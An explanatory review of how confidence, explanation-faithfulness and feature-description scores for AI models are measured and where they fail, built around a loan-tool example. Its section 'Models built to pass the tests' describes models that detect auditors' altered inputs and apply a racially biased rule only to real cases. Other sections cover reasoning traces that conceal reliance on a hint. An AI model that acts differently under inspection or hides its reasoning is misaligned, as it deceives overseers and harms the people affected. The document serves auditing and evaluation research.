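### Where a confidence score comes from

The simplest source of a confidence score is the model's own output probabilities. A loan classifier computes a raw value for "reject" and another for "approve", then converts them into probabilities that sum to 1. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word), and researchers often take the geometric mean of these over the answer so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. The resulting score measures how likely the model is to write those words, which can differ from how likely the statement is to be true. This method also requires access to the probabilities, which most commercial interfaces to leading models don't offer,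 according to *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

Stated confidence needs no such access, because the user just asks the model for it. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) told models to add a whole number from 0 to 100 to each answer, with 25 meaning a random guess among four options. But the number is generated text, and it can depend on the wording of the request. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave models answers to rate, and stated confidence barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

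Agreement is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer. If a model answers a question ten times and eight of the answers are "reject", the score is 0.8. The score does not detect errors that the model repeats. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples from the GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question in each run. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, the largest model reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Shuffling the options showed that some of the agreement came from a preference for certain positions in the list. Measuring agreement also takes a lot of compute, and agreement is hard to define for a long program or a task with many steps.

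A separate estimator learns from graded answers. One type, a probe, predicts correctness from the model's internal activations. Zhang and colleagues' method, XConf, instead finds the 50 past tasks most similar to the new one in content and stated confidence, and calculates the share that the model got right. It averages this share with a new confidence score that the model states after reading the records of those tasks. Calculating the share works much like the fitted table in the loan example, with similar tasks in place of fixed cells. Any such estimator needs enough graded cases that resemble the new one.

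### Temperature scaling

The standard correction for output probabilities dates from 2017, when Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that newer networks were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated. Part of their explanation is that a network can continue to reduce its training loss after it classifies nearly every training example correctly, simply by becoming more confident. Temperature scaling corrects this with a single number, T:

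1. Set aside cases with known answers that the network has not trained on.
2. Take the raw values z that the network computes for the options in each case, and divide them all by T.
3. Convert the results into probabilities, so that option k gets exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T).
4. Choose the T that minimises the average of −log(probability of the correct answer) over the cases set aside.
5. Apply the same T to new cases.

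Suppose the raw values are 2.6 for "reject" and 0 for "approve". With T = 1, the confidence in "reject" is 0.93, and with T = 2, it is 0.79. The answer stays the same because dividing both values by T does not change which is larger.

In one of the 2017 tests, the method reduced the calibration error of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% on images in 100 categories. It brought no gain on a set of news articles, where the error was already below 1%.

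With only two options, temperature scaling also preserves the order of the cases, so it can't improve discrimination. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports a failed attempt at temperature scaling and similarly explains that the method cannot create a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) describes a further problem with some language models, which put almost all the probability on one token. The gaps between raw values were so large that they were no longer useful for judging correctness.

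### How well current models' scores match accuracy

ConfidenceBench tested the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, asking each model every question three times. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known texts, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. Calibration error ranged from 0.067 for GPT-5 at its standard setting to 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Five of the 15 models had a larger mean squared error than someone who guessed at random and always stated 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, at 83%, but its calibration error was 0.086, compared with 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6, which was 76% accurate.

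A good result on one test doesn't carry over to another. *HLE-Verified* (2026) tested models on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of questions, before and after correcting faulty items. Opus 4.6 had a calibration error of 40 points on the original set and 32 on the corrected one. The two benchmarks may calculate the error differently, but on the harder questions the model was far less reliable than its stated confidence implied. The 8-point drop also shows that mistakes in an answer key can look like overconfidence. A lender who uses a second officer's judgement as the standard would face the same problem.

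Many confidence scores also cluster near the top of the scale. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers scores between 90 and 100. In one condition, 123 answers in that range had a mean stated confidence of 98.5, but only 83% were correct. High scores can still be reliable. On the proof tasks in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2's calibration error was 0.12 overall but only 0.008 at its highest confidence level. Gemini 3.1's error was 0.12 both overall and at the top level, where a user is most likely to rely on an answer without checking.

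A model's accuracy affects its calibration error, which complicates comparisons between models. If two models give every answer a confidence of 0.95 and are right 90% and 70% of the time, their calibration errors are 0.05 and 0.25, although they assign confidence in the same way. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared small and large open models after adjusting for accuracy. The adjustment reversed the ranking in up to 53% of comparisons, depending on the method. This undermines claims that larger models are better at judging their own answers. A lender choosing a tool still needs the unadjusted error on its own files, because that is the error its officers will face.

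### Comparisons on the same questions

Kim and Kang compared stated confidence with token probabilities while keeping each answer fixed. They used five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, released between 2024 and 2026, on four question sets, which gave 20 settings. They calculated the token probability of each answer after different preceding texts. The averages were:

| Score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
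|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The two token scores have almost the same calibration error, but for opposite reasons. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question, which was too low in 18 of the 20 settings, and 0.732 after the original prompt, which was too high in all 20. Changing the text also changed which answers ranked highest, and in 8 settings it changed whether stated confidence or token probability had the lower calibration error. Toolmakers who advertise "model confidence" without specifying how they measure it therefore omit a detail that can decide the result.

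Ding added agreement to the comparison, using 50 GPQA questions and GPT-4.1 mini. The correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability the model gave to its answer being true. None of the three is clearly best, because the intervals are wide and stated confidence was available for only 39 questions. Averaging their ranks gave a correlation of 0.30, about the same as agreement alone, but a calibration error of 0.13, compared with 0.30 for agreement. Much of that improvement may come from the scale of the combined score. Ranks average about one half, and this model gets about half of GPQA right, so the average score would roughly match the model's accuracy even if the score were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

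A probe can give more accurate confidence levels than the ones a model states. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared the two on 3,020 forecasts by an 8-billion-parameter model. Discrimination was about 0.76 for both, but calibration error was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for stated confidence. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 0.93 came true only 70% of the time.

The largest comparison is by Zhang and colleagues, who tested four models on nine benchmarks covering reasoning, code, images and multi-step tasks. XConf matched or beat ten-sample agreement at separating correct from incorrect answers in 23 of 24 comparisons, with much lower calibration error and a tenth of the generation compute. This comparison favored XConf because it used graded outcomes and agreement did not. But the researchers also applied standard corrections to stated confidence using the same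 outcomes, and XConf still had the best average results on every benchmark. Both the probe and XConf learned from graded answers, which seems to matter more than the choice among the other three sources.

### When a good average misleads

Suppose the loan tool gives 1,000 files a score of 0.93 and gets 930 right. It is right on 784 of the 800 salaried applicants (98%) and 146 of the 200 self-employed applicants (73%). The calibration error is zero, but an officer with a threshold of 0.8 should check every self-employed applicant.

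In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect using questions of controlled difficulty. They asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to guess a person's age at death from their sex and the age they had already reached, and to state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supplied the true probabilities. For the narrowest range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true chance was 9.6%. Across all the questions, Claude Sonnet 4 looked slightly cautious, with an average confidence of 49.8% against a true chance of 54.0%. But it was more overconfident on harder questions, by about 20 points when the best possible guess had a 20% chance of being right compared with an 80% chance.

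Overconfidence can also differ by language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) calculated an overconfidence rate based on strongly worded answers that were wrong. For GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the rate was 18% in Mandarin and 11% in English.

Multicalibration addresses this by requiring the score to be calibrated within each group, even when groups overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a user who could then trust the score on average across medical questions. But the designer has to list the groups first and may not think to include self-employment. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) used a decision tree to find groups with similar errors and fitted a separate correction to each.

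New kinds of data cause a different failure. Guo and colleagues assumed that the cases used for calibration come from the same distribution as those the model will face later. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) shows that calibration error can be higher when they don't. Its score was the average stated confidence over repeated samples that agreed on the answer. A training method reduced the calibration error from 17.6 to 9.7 points on familiar kinds of question, and from 30.5 to 18.2 on unfamiliar ones. A designer who tested the method only on familiar questions would underestimate the error on unfamiliar ones by about half.

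Correcting a confidence score can make it worse when the type of question changes. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), one version of the calibrator did well on data similar to its training data, but did worse than uncorrected token probabilities when applied to a different kind of mathematics problem. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe trained on trivia questions still ranked answers to mathematics problems usefully, but its probabilities no longer matched how often the answers were correct.

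Post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text, can change the scores without any change in the data. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. Reasoning accuracy improved, but average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and calibration error on competition mathematics rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The model was already badly calibrated, so this is evidence that training shifted its confidence rather than that it spoiled a good score. The scores also became more tightly bunched. An office that accepted answers scoring above 0.95 without checking them would probably have checked most answers before this training and few afterwards.

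How a model is trained can affect its calibration. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), the average calibration error was 0.034 after supervised training, which for some tasks used the model's own correct answers, and 0.135 after reinforcement learning. A calibration result therefore applies only to the version of the model that was tested.

### The effect on a trust rating

The loan tool's badge combined a confidence of 0.93 with a faithfulness score of 0.81. Suppose the confidence is as inflated as the forecasting model's, so that answers with this score are right only 70% of the time. Each rule then gives a higher rating than it would with the correct input:

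| Rule | Rating with 0.93 | Rating with 0.70 | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone, or a gate that the explanation passes | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Average | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| Product | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Minimum | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.11 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the officer would rely on the answer under every rule except the product. Relying on it has an expected cost of 0.30 × 5 = 1.5, while a check costs 1. The product rule gives the right result here only because it multiplies by the faithfulness score, and it would also lead to a check if the 0.93 were accurate.

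A table fitted to recent outcomes from the same version of the model would show 0.70 and a recommendation to check. For GPT-5.6 Sol's answers in the top range, such a table would replace 98.5 with about 83, but the officer still wouldn't know which of those answers to check.

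## Tests of faithfulness scores for explanations of single answers

No later outcome shows why a model gave an answer, so tests of faithfulness change the input or the explanation and measure how the model's output responds. The tests differ in what they change and in which response counts as evidence of faithfulness.

### How the scores work

Write s(x) for the model's score for its answer given the full input x, and R for the parts of the input that an explanation names. Two widely used scores remove R or keep only R:

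comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model's score depended on the named parts. Low sufficiency is also good because it means those parts are enough to support the answer. When an explanation gives every word an importance score, researchers usually calculate each measure for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average its values.

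The loan tool's "reject" score was 0.93. Suppose it falls to 0.35 when the input leaves out debt and missed payments, and to 0.78 when the input contains only those two factors. An explanation that lists the two then has a comprehensiveness of 0.58 and a sufficiency of 0.15.

The tool's 0.81 is a faithfulness correlation. In its general form, the software replaces random sets S of a fixed size with default values and computes

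Corr( s(x) − s(x without S), Σ φ_j for j in S ),

where φ_j is the importance that the explanation gives to factor j. The loan tool used sets of one factor.

Some methods explain a model by imitating it near the case in question. LIME, which dates from 2016, makes altered copies of the input, records the model's score for each, and fits a simple linear formula g to the results. The coefficients of this local surrogate model are the explanation. A common measure of how well g imitates the model is

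agreement = 1 − Σ w(z) (s(z) − g(z))² / Σ w(z) (s(z) − s̄)²,

where z runs over the copies, w(z) gives more weight to copies close to the original, and s̄ is the weighted average of the model's scores. Perfect imitation gives 1. For the loan file, take a formula that starts at 0.93 and subtracts the listed importance of every missing factor. Over the original file, the four copies with one factor missing and the two copies with two missing, all weighted equally, the agreement is 0.64.

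| Score for the same loan list | Value | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness of the top two factors | 0.58 | high |
| Sufficiency of the top two factors | 0.15 | low |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.81 | high |
| Agreement of the surrogate | 0.64 | high |

A tool could label any of these scores "faithfulness", but they are sensitive to different mistakes. For example, the list wrongly ranks debt above missed payments. Swapping the two would raise the correlation to 0.99 but would not change comprehensiveness or sufficiency, because the top two factors would still be the same.

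All four depend on how the software "removes" a factor. It might substitute a zero, a blank or the value of an average applicant, and each choice can give different numbers. A file with no debt figure may also be unlike anything in the model's training data, so the score may fall partly because the file is unusual.

For reasoning traces, researchers can delete one step at a time. If a trace has T steps and ends in answer a, the step-removal score is

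(1/T) Σ | P(a given the full trace) − P(a given the trace without step i) |.

If the probability of the answer is 0.90 with the full trace and 0.50, 0.80 and 0.90 after each of three deletions, the score is the average drop, (0.40 + 0.10 + 0) / 3 = 0.17. Related tests cut the trace short, insert a mistake or replace the text with dots, and an unchanged answer is a sign that the trace was not faithful. When a test only rewords the trace, a changed answer suggests unfaithfulness, because an answer that follows from the reasoning should not depend on the wording.

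In another test, an experimenter adds a hint that points to a wrong answer, keeps the cases in which the model switches to that answer, and counts the traces that acknowledge the hint. This gives a rate for the whole set of traces but only a yes or no for each trace.

### Why the criteria disagree

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives an example in which four methods explain the same film-review prediction. LIME's explanation ranks first on a score that counts how many words must be removed before the prediction changes, but last on sufficiency.

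*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* accounts for such reversals by rewriting eight criteria as settings of one formula:

Faith(e; x, s) = A over ω ~ ν of [ ℓ(ω; s) ]

Here e is the explanation, ν determines which altered inputs to compare with the original, ℓ evaluates the model's response to each comparison ω, and A combines the results into one number. Each rewritten criterion ranks every pair of explanations exactly as the original criterion does.

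| Criterion | Altered inputs | Good sign | Combined by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Perturbations from a chosen distribution | Importances predict the change in score | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of factors replaced | Larger summed importance goes with a larger fall | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Named factors removed | Score falls | One comparison |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Top factors disturbed, a few more each time | Score falls early | Mean |
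| Prediction gap, important factors | Top factors changed at random | Score moves in either direction | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Only named factors kept | Score stays high | One comparison |
| Insertion curve | Top factors restored, a few more each time | Score recovers early | Mean |
| Prediction gap, unimportant factors | Remaining factors changed at random | Score stays the same | Mean |

An appendix works through a small case with four factors, each either present or absent. Three explanations compete, and each gives every factor an importance. With the numbers rescaled so that the model's score runs from 0 to 1, the results are:

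| Top two factors in the explanation | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

A different explanation scores best on each criterion. The first explanation states exactly how much the model's score falls when any one factor is removed (0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05), so its infidelity is zero. But the model scores only 0.05 when given just that explanation's top two factors, so its sufficiency is the worst of the three.

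### Could more data settle it?

The paper considers three possible sources of such disagreement. Researchers might have rival concepts of faithfulness, they might be measuring the same quantity with different errors, or they might share a concept too general to determine a test. The paper argues for the third, because a list of factors can be read as more than one claim. "Debt and missed payments" might mean that the rejection depended on them or that they were enough to produce it.

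The four-factor example tests this argument well because it contains no measurement error. Anyone can look up the model's score for every input the three criteria use, yet the criteria still produce different winners. More data about that model would not resolve the disagreement.

However, the paper limits its conclusion to behavioural tests of explanations that highlight inputs. Its formula covers only criteria that compare the model's scores on different inputs, so it excludes tests that retrain the model or examine its internal computation. It therefore also leaves out a rival concept of faithfulness, in which an explanation must match that computation. The eight criteria were chosen partly for their variety.

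Data can also rule out a score that cannot separate real explanations from random numbers, since it is a poor measure under any reading of "faithful". The use of an explanation can settle some of the questions that data leave open. In the United States, a lender that rejects an applicant must disclose the "principal reasons". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved one and dividing the difference between their scores among the factors. The paper argues for a comparison with someone near the approval threshold, because the notice explains why the lender rejected the application instead of approving it. The method permits this, but the researchers' own illustration uses a much stronger applicant.

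It is harder to decide how to treat factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the log-odds of default, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The bank's method splits the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice that lists two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either omitted factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named one. If the lender had recorded an applicant's credit use wrongly, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

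Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, changing only one has no effect, so both would seem irrelevant. The purpose of the notice is therefore a reason to object to the bank's rule, but it doesn't determine a better one.

### Tests with explanations known to be worse

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) describes the lack of a known true reason for a model's answer as a main challenge in comparing faithfulness scores. To get around this, researchers build pairs of explanations in which one should be less faithful than the other. Diagnosticity is how often a score puts such pairs in the right order.

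Chan and colleagues made the worse explanation in each pair by giving each word a random importance. They tested two older types of text classifier on three datasets, with 8,000 pairs for each combination. Comprehensiveness ordered about 76% of pairs correctly and sufficiency about 74%. A score based on whether removing the most important word changes the decision ordered only 8% to 10% correctly. Removing one word seldom changes a decision, so most pairs tied, and ties counted as failures.

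Distinguishing an explanation from random importances is an easy test for a faithfulness score. A loan officer is more likely to see a list of factors that looks sensible but is wrong, and passing the random test is weak evidence that the score would detect the error.

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) made the comparison harder by editing one copy of a language model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Asked whether she is a singer, both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, she is a researcher" is faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second, although it is as fluent as "No, she is a lawyer."

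They tested seven scores on four tasks, using models with 7 billion and 9 billion parameters. A coin flip would order half the pairs correctly. No score beat that by a statistically significant margin on every task with both models, and none did on questions that needed several steps of reasoning. The rewording test was the most consistent. It ordered more than half the pairs correctly in all 8 measurements, significantly so in 5, but its results ranged only from 51% to 61%.

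Other scores did very well in some cases. Replacing the trace with dots gave 0.82 for fact-checking with one model and 0.28 with the other. CC-SHAP, which checks whether the same input words contribute to the answer and to the explanation, reached 0.94 on analogies with one model but only 0.32 with the other. The 0.94 is especially uncertain because the edits may have failed on the analogy task, in which case the explanations counted as faithful may not have been faithful. The researchers checked the edits by measuring whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other one, and on analogies this happened less than half the time.

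The lowest results, near zero and far below chance, came from scores that give only a yes or a no, partly because most pairs tied. When the researchers scored the change in the answer's probability instead, the dots test on fact-checking rose from 0.01 to 0.82 with the same model. A tool that rounds its faithfulness score to "pass" or "fail" therefore discards much of the information in it. The researchers also tried four of the scores on larger versions of the models, up to 72 billion parameters, and found no consistent improvement.

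*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) ranked models' written explanations by two faithfulness scores, one of them taken from Shailya and colleagues' work, and used the top-ranked ones as examples in prompts. The two scores could disagree substantially, so the choice of score affected which examples were selected and how much they helped.

### Who decides whether a trace admits the hint

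In the hint test, the experimenter knows that the hint was there and that the answer changed, which seems to avoid these problems, but a person or a classifier still has to read the trace. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) had three automatic classifiers read the same 10,276 traces from 12 open-weight models, all from cases where the model had switched to the wrong answer that the hint suggested.

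The simplest classifier searched for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and found that 74.4% of traces acknowledged the hint. The second accepted all of these matches and had a panel of three language models review only the remaining traces, so it could only raise the rate, which reached 82.6%. The third asked a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4, whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, and gave a rate of 69.7%.

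The differences were largest for hints that appealed to the user's or an expert's opinion:

| Type of hint | Patterns plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion (sycophancy) | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Unethical access to information | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| Grader | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

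Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. On the opinion hints, the panel method accepted 883 traces that Sonnet did not, while Sonnet accepted 2 that the panel method did not. Young's explanation is that one method checks for a mention of the hint and the other for dependence on it. For example, a trace might mention that a professor favours option C, then derive C from scratch as if the remark had played no part.

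The stricter standard seems more relevant to someone deciding whether to believe a trace, because the model did switch to the hinted answer. But Young doesn't claim that any of the three classifiers is correct, and the comparison alone can't show which one is.

The overall rates also understate how much the classifiers disagree on single answers, which matters for a tool that rates them one at a time. The panel method and Sonnet differ by 13 percentage points on average, but they gave different verdicts on 27% of traces, because some of their disagreements cancel out. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the panel method and seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. A lender comparing two vendors' published rates would need to know that both had used the same classifier.

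### A score that ranked traces backwards

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compares the step-removal score with human judgement. It uses FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of reasoning traces that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The paper has step-removal scores for 633 of these traces, all from two small open models.

Their measure was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the same quantity as discrimination, applied to faithful and unfaithful traces instead of correct and wrong answers. Suppose three faithful traces score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and two unfaithful ones score 0.3 and 0.4. The faithful trace scores higher in two of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.33. A score that cannot tell the two kinds of trace apart gives 0.5, and a clearly lower value means that unfaithful traces tend to score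 higher than faithful ones.

The step-removal score had an AUROC of 0.349 (95% interval 0.305 to 0.389), meaning that the unfaithful trace scored as more faithful in about 65% of pairs. The AUROC was 0.333 among traces with correct answers and 0.470 among traces with wrong answers, which is compatible with chance. The overall figure also includes pairs in which one trace had a correct answer and the other a wrong one. When the faithful trace had the correct answer and the unfaithful trace the wrong one, the AUROC was 0.300.

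Angdembay and colleagues propose that the score measures how tightly the answer depends on the written steps. If a model can work out 12 × 15 and an experimenter deletes a step from its trace, the model can fill the gap and still answer 180, so the score is low. A model that wrote its steps to justify an answer it could not have found itself cannot fill the gap, so the deletion changes its answer and the score is high. The average scores fit this account, since among traces with correct answers, those labelled faithful averaged 0.230 and those labelled unfaithful averaged 0.405.

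A second experiment used no human labels. The researchers collected traces in which a model first answered wrongly, then switched to the correct answer after a hint, without mentioning the hint. They compared these with traces for problems the model had solved unaided. The AUROC was 0.389 for one model and 0.251 for the other. This supports the proposed mechanism but is weaker evidence that the score is generally lower for faithful traces. As the researchers acknowledge, the faithful traces all came from problems the model could solve alone, where deletions should matter least.

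The human labels also have a weakness. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, then labels made by reading traces partly record plausibility. The labelers may also have been influenced by whether the answer was correct. In the version of the benchmark the study used, 69% of the unfaithful traces had wrong answers, and knowing only that an answer was wrong identified unfaithful traces better (0.696) than any algorithmic score did. So the step-removal score disagrees with the labels, but the labels may be partly at fault.

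Reversing the score would not fix it. The reversed score reaches an AUROC of 0.651 overall but only 0.530 on wrong answers, and it would give its highest marks to traces that have no effect on the answer. The best performer was a language model, GPT-4o-mini, that read the question and the trace and rated how unfaithful the trace seemed. Its AUROC was 0.782 overall and 0.830 on correct answers, but only 0.679 on wrong answers, where an officer would most need help. It may also have done well partly because its ratings and the labellers' judgements both depended on how convincing a trace looked.

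Similar failures also appear in tests that don't rely on human labels. Angdembay and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation in which Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva tested related scores on constructed cases with known answers and found AUROCs below chance. Given these results and Zaman and Srivastava's, faulty labels are unlikely to explain the whole problem.

The gate shows a rating only when faithfulness is high enough. Given these findings, a gate based on the step-removal score would tend to withhold ratings for correct answers with faithful traces and show ratings for correct answers with invented traces.

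### Models built to pass the tests

The failures so far were accidental, but Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a model's builder can also cause them on purpose. LIME and similar methods query a model with altered copies of real cases, and these copies often look artificial. The researchers built models that detected whether an input was a real case or an altered copy, then applied a racially biased rule to real cases and a harmless rule to the copies. The explanations therefore described the harmless rule.

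A dishonest vendor could build the loan tool this way, so that postcode decides the outcome for real files and missed payments decide it for altered copies. LIME would list missed payments. The surrogate could agree closely with the model, because it is fitted and checked mostly on altered copies. Comprehensiveness could also be high, since the copy without missed payments would get a low "reject" score. Both tests rely on altered copies, as LIME does, so they can fail to detect that postcode decides the real files.

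The disguise works best when the two rules give the same answer for the real file. Suppose instead that the tool rejects an applicant with a perfect payment record because of her postcode. Any change to her file, even a trivial one to the size of the loan, would switch the model to the harmless rule and turn the rejection into an approval. It is therefore a warning sign if the model's output jumps by the same amount whichever factor changes.

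An auditor can counter this mechanism by drawing replacement values from similar real applicants, which makes the copies harder to recognise, although a better detector might still identify them. Comparing real applicants who differ in little except postcode is a stronger defence, because the model must apply its actual rule to all of them. But close matches may be scarce, because postcode is often related to income and credit history. With access to the model's code or parameters, the auditor could look for the two-part design directly.

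A provider can also mislead without tampering with the model. *Navigating Disagreement* cites earlier work on how the ambiguity of explanations lets providers choose ones that are hard to contest. In the four-factor example, a vendor could call any of the three explanations the most faithful and cite a published criterion to support the claim.

### What a displayed 0.81 can support

For the loan tool, the 0.81 supports only the claim that, among the four listed factors, removing those with larger stated importance tends to lower the "reject" score more.

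A correlation of 0.81 is less impressive than it looks when there are only four factors. There are 24 ways to assign the importances 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to them, and 3 of these give a correlation at least as high as the tool's, so a random order would reach 0.81 one time in eight. Showing that chance beside the score would take the vendor almost no effort, and it would stop officers from reading 0.81 as strong evidence.

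The test also can't detect factors that the list leaves out. If postcode is not among the four factors, the software never removes it, and the correlation could be 0.81 whether or not the model relies on postcode. Before copying the reasons into a letter, the officer could run a better check by replacing all four factors at once with the values of an applicant who was only just approved. If the model still gives "reject" a high score, something outside the list is supporting the rejection.

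The same number would mean something else under a reasoning trace. A step-removal score of 0.81 would mean that deleting a step changes the answer's probability by 0.81 on average, so the answer depends heavily on the text. Given the evidence from FaithCoT-Bench, that dependence could be a reason to be more suspicious when the answer is correct. A hint-test score of 0.81 would be the share of traces in an earlier experiment that a particular classifier accepted, and the officer couldn't tell from it whether the trace on her screen is one of them.

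## Tests of scores for descriptions of a model's internal features

Some tools describe parts of a model in words instead of explaining a single answer. Suppose the loan tool runs on a language model and shows the officer that a feature labelled "missed payments" was active while the model processed the file, with a description score of 0.92. She would probably conclude that missed payments counted against the applicant, but the usual scores for such descriptions are calculated without using the model's answer.

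### What a feature is

When a language model reads a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Single numbers in the list rarely have a clear meaning, because the model uses them for many unrelated purposes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, small network that researchers train to rewrite the list x as a sum of a few recurring patterns:

x ≈ b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_m d_m

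Here b is a constant, d_i is a fixed pattern and f_i is its strength, which is zero when feature i is inactive. Training rewards an accurate sum and penalises the use of many patterns at once. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives typical sizes of 16,384 to 262,144 features, usually with fewer than 1% active on any input. In its examples, one feature is active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and another on "freind", "adress" and "recieve".

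Models have too many features for people to label by hand, so a language model reads texts on which a feature is active and writes a description. Neuronpedia, a public website, lets users search 50 million features and similar patterns by description. A feature's page can show the description, which model wrote it, example texts and the words that the feature makes more or less likely. Some pages show only "No Explanations Found" in place of a description. The site also displays scores for descriptions, but according to Kim and colleagues, it offers little guidance on which features to inspect for failures.

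### How the usual score works

A second language model, the scorer, reads the description and predicts where the feature is active. There are three common versions:

- In simulation, the scorer predicts a strength for every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths.
- In detection, the scorer decides whether the feature is active anywhere in a text.
- In fuzzing, software marks some tokens in each text, and the scorer decides whether they fit the description.

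A common measure for the last two is balanced accuracy. It averages the share of active texts that the scorer accepts and the share of inactive texts that it rejects. If the scorer accepts 18 of 20 active texts and rejects 4 of 5 inactive ones, the score is (0.90 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.85.

Each version has its own bias. EleutherAI, a research group that builds scoring software, warns that simulation favours broad descriptions. If a feature responds to "stop" only in certain contexts, a scorer that marks every "stop" can still get a high correlation.

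### A rule that never reads the description

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, asked how high a simple rule could score by using only the way the test was built. One test set was OpenAI's 2023 simulation benchmark, which contains GPT-4's descriptions of neurons, or computing units, in GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, the benchmark lists a mix of random texts and texts that strongly activate the neuron, starting with the five that activate it most.

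Chen's rule predicts 1 for every token in those five texts and 0 everywhere else. Over 400 neurons, its average correlation was 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulator, and it scored higher on 287 of the neurons.

A small invented example shows how this can happen. Take two texts of four tokens, with these actual strengths:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
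| Text A | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Text B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rule that predicts 1 for every token in text A and 0 for every token in text B has a correlation of 0.5 with these numbers, although it doesn't distinguish between tokens within either text. The benchmark calculates one correlation over all tokens, so predicting which texts activate the feature is enough for a moderate score.

GPT-4's simulator did not receive the order of the texts, so the result doesn't show that it used this shortcut. Chen also chose the rule after looking at the data, which makes the rule's score somewhat optimistic. Even so, the 0.160 is hard to treat as evidence about the descriptions, because a rule that ignores them scores higher.

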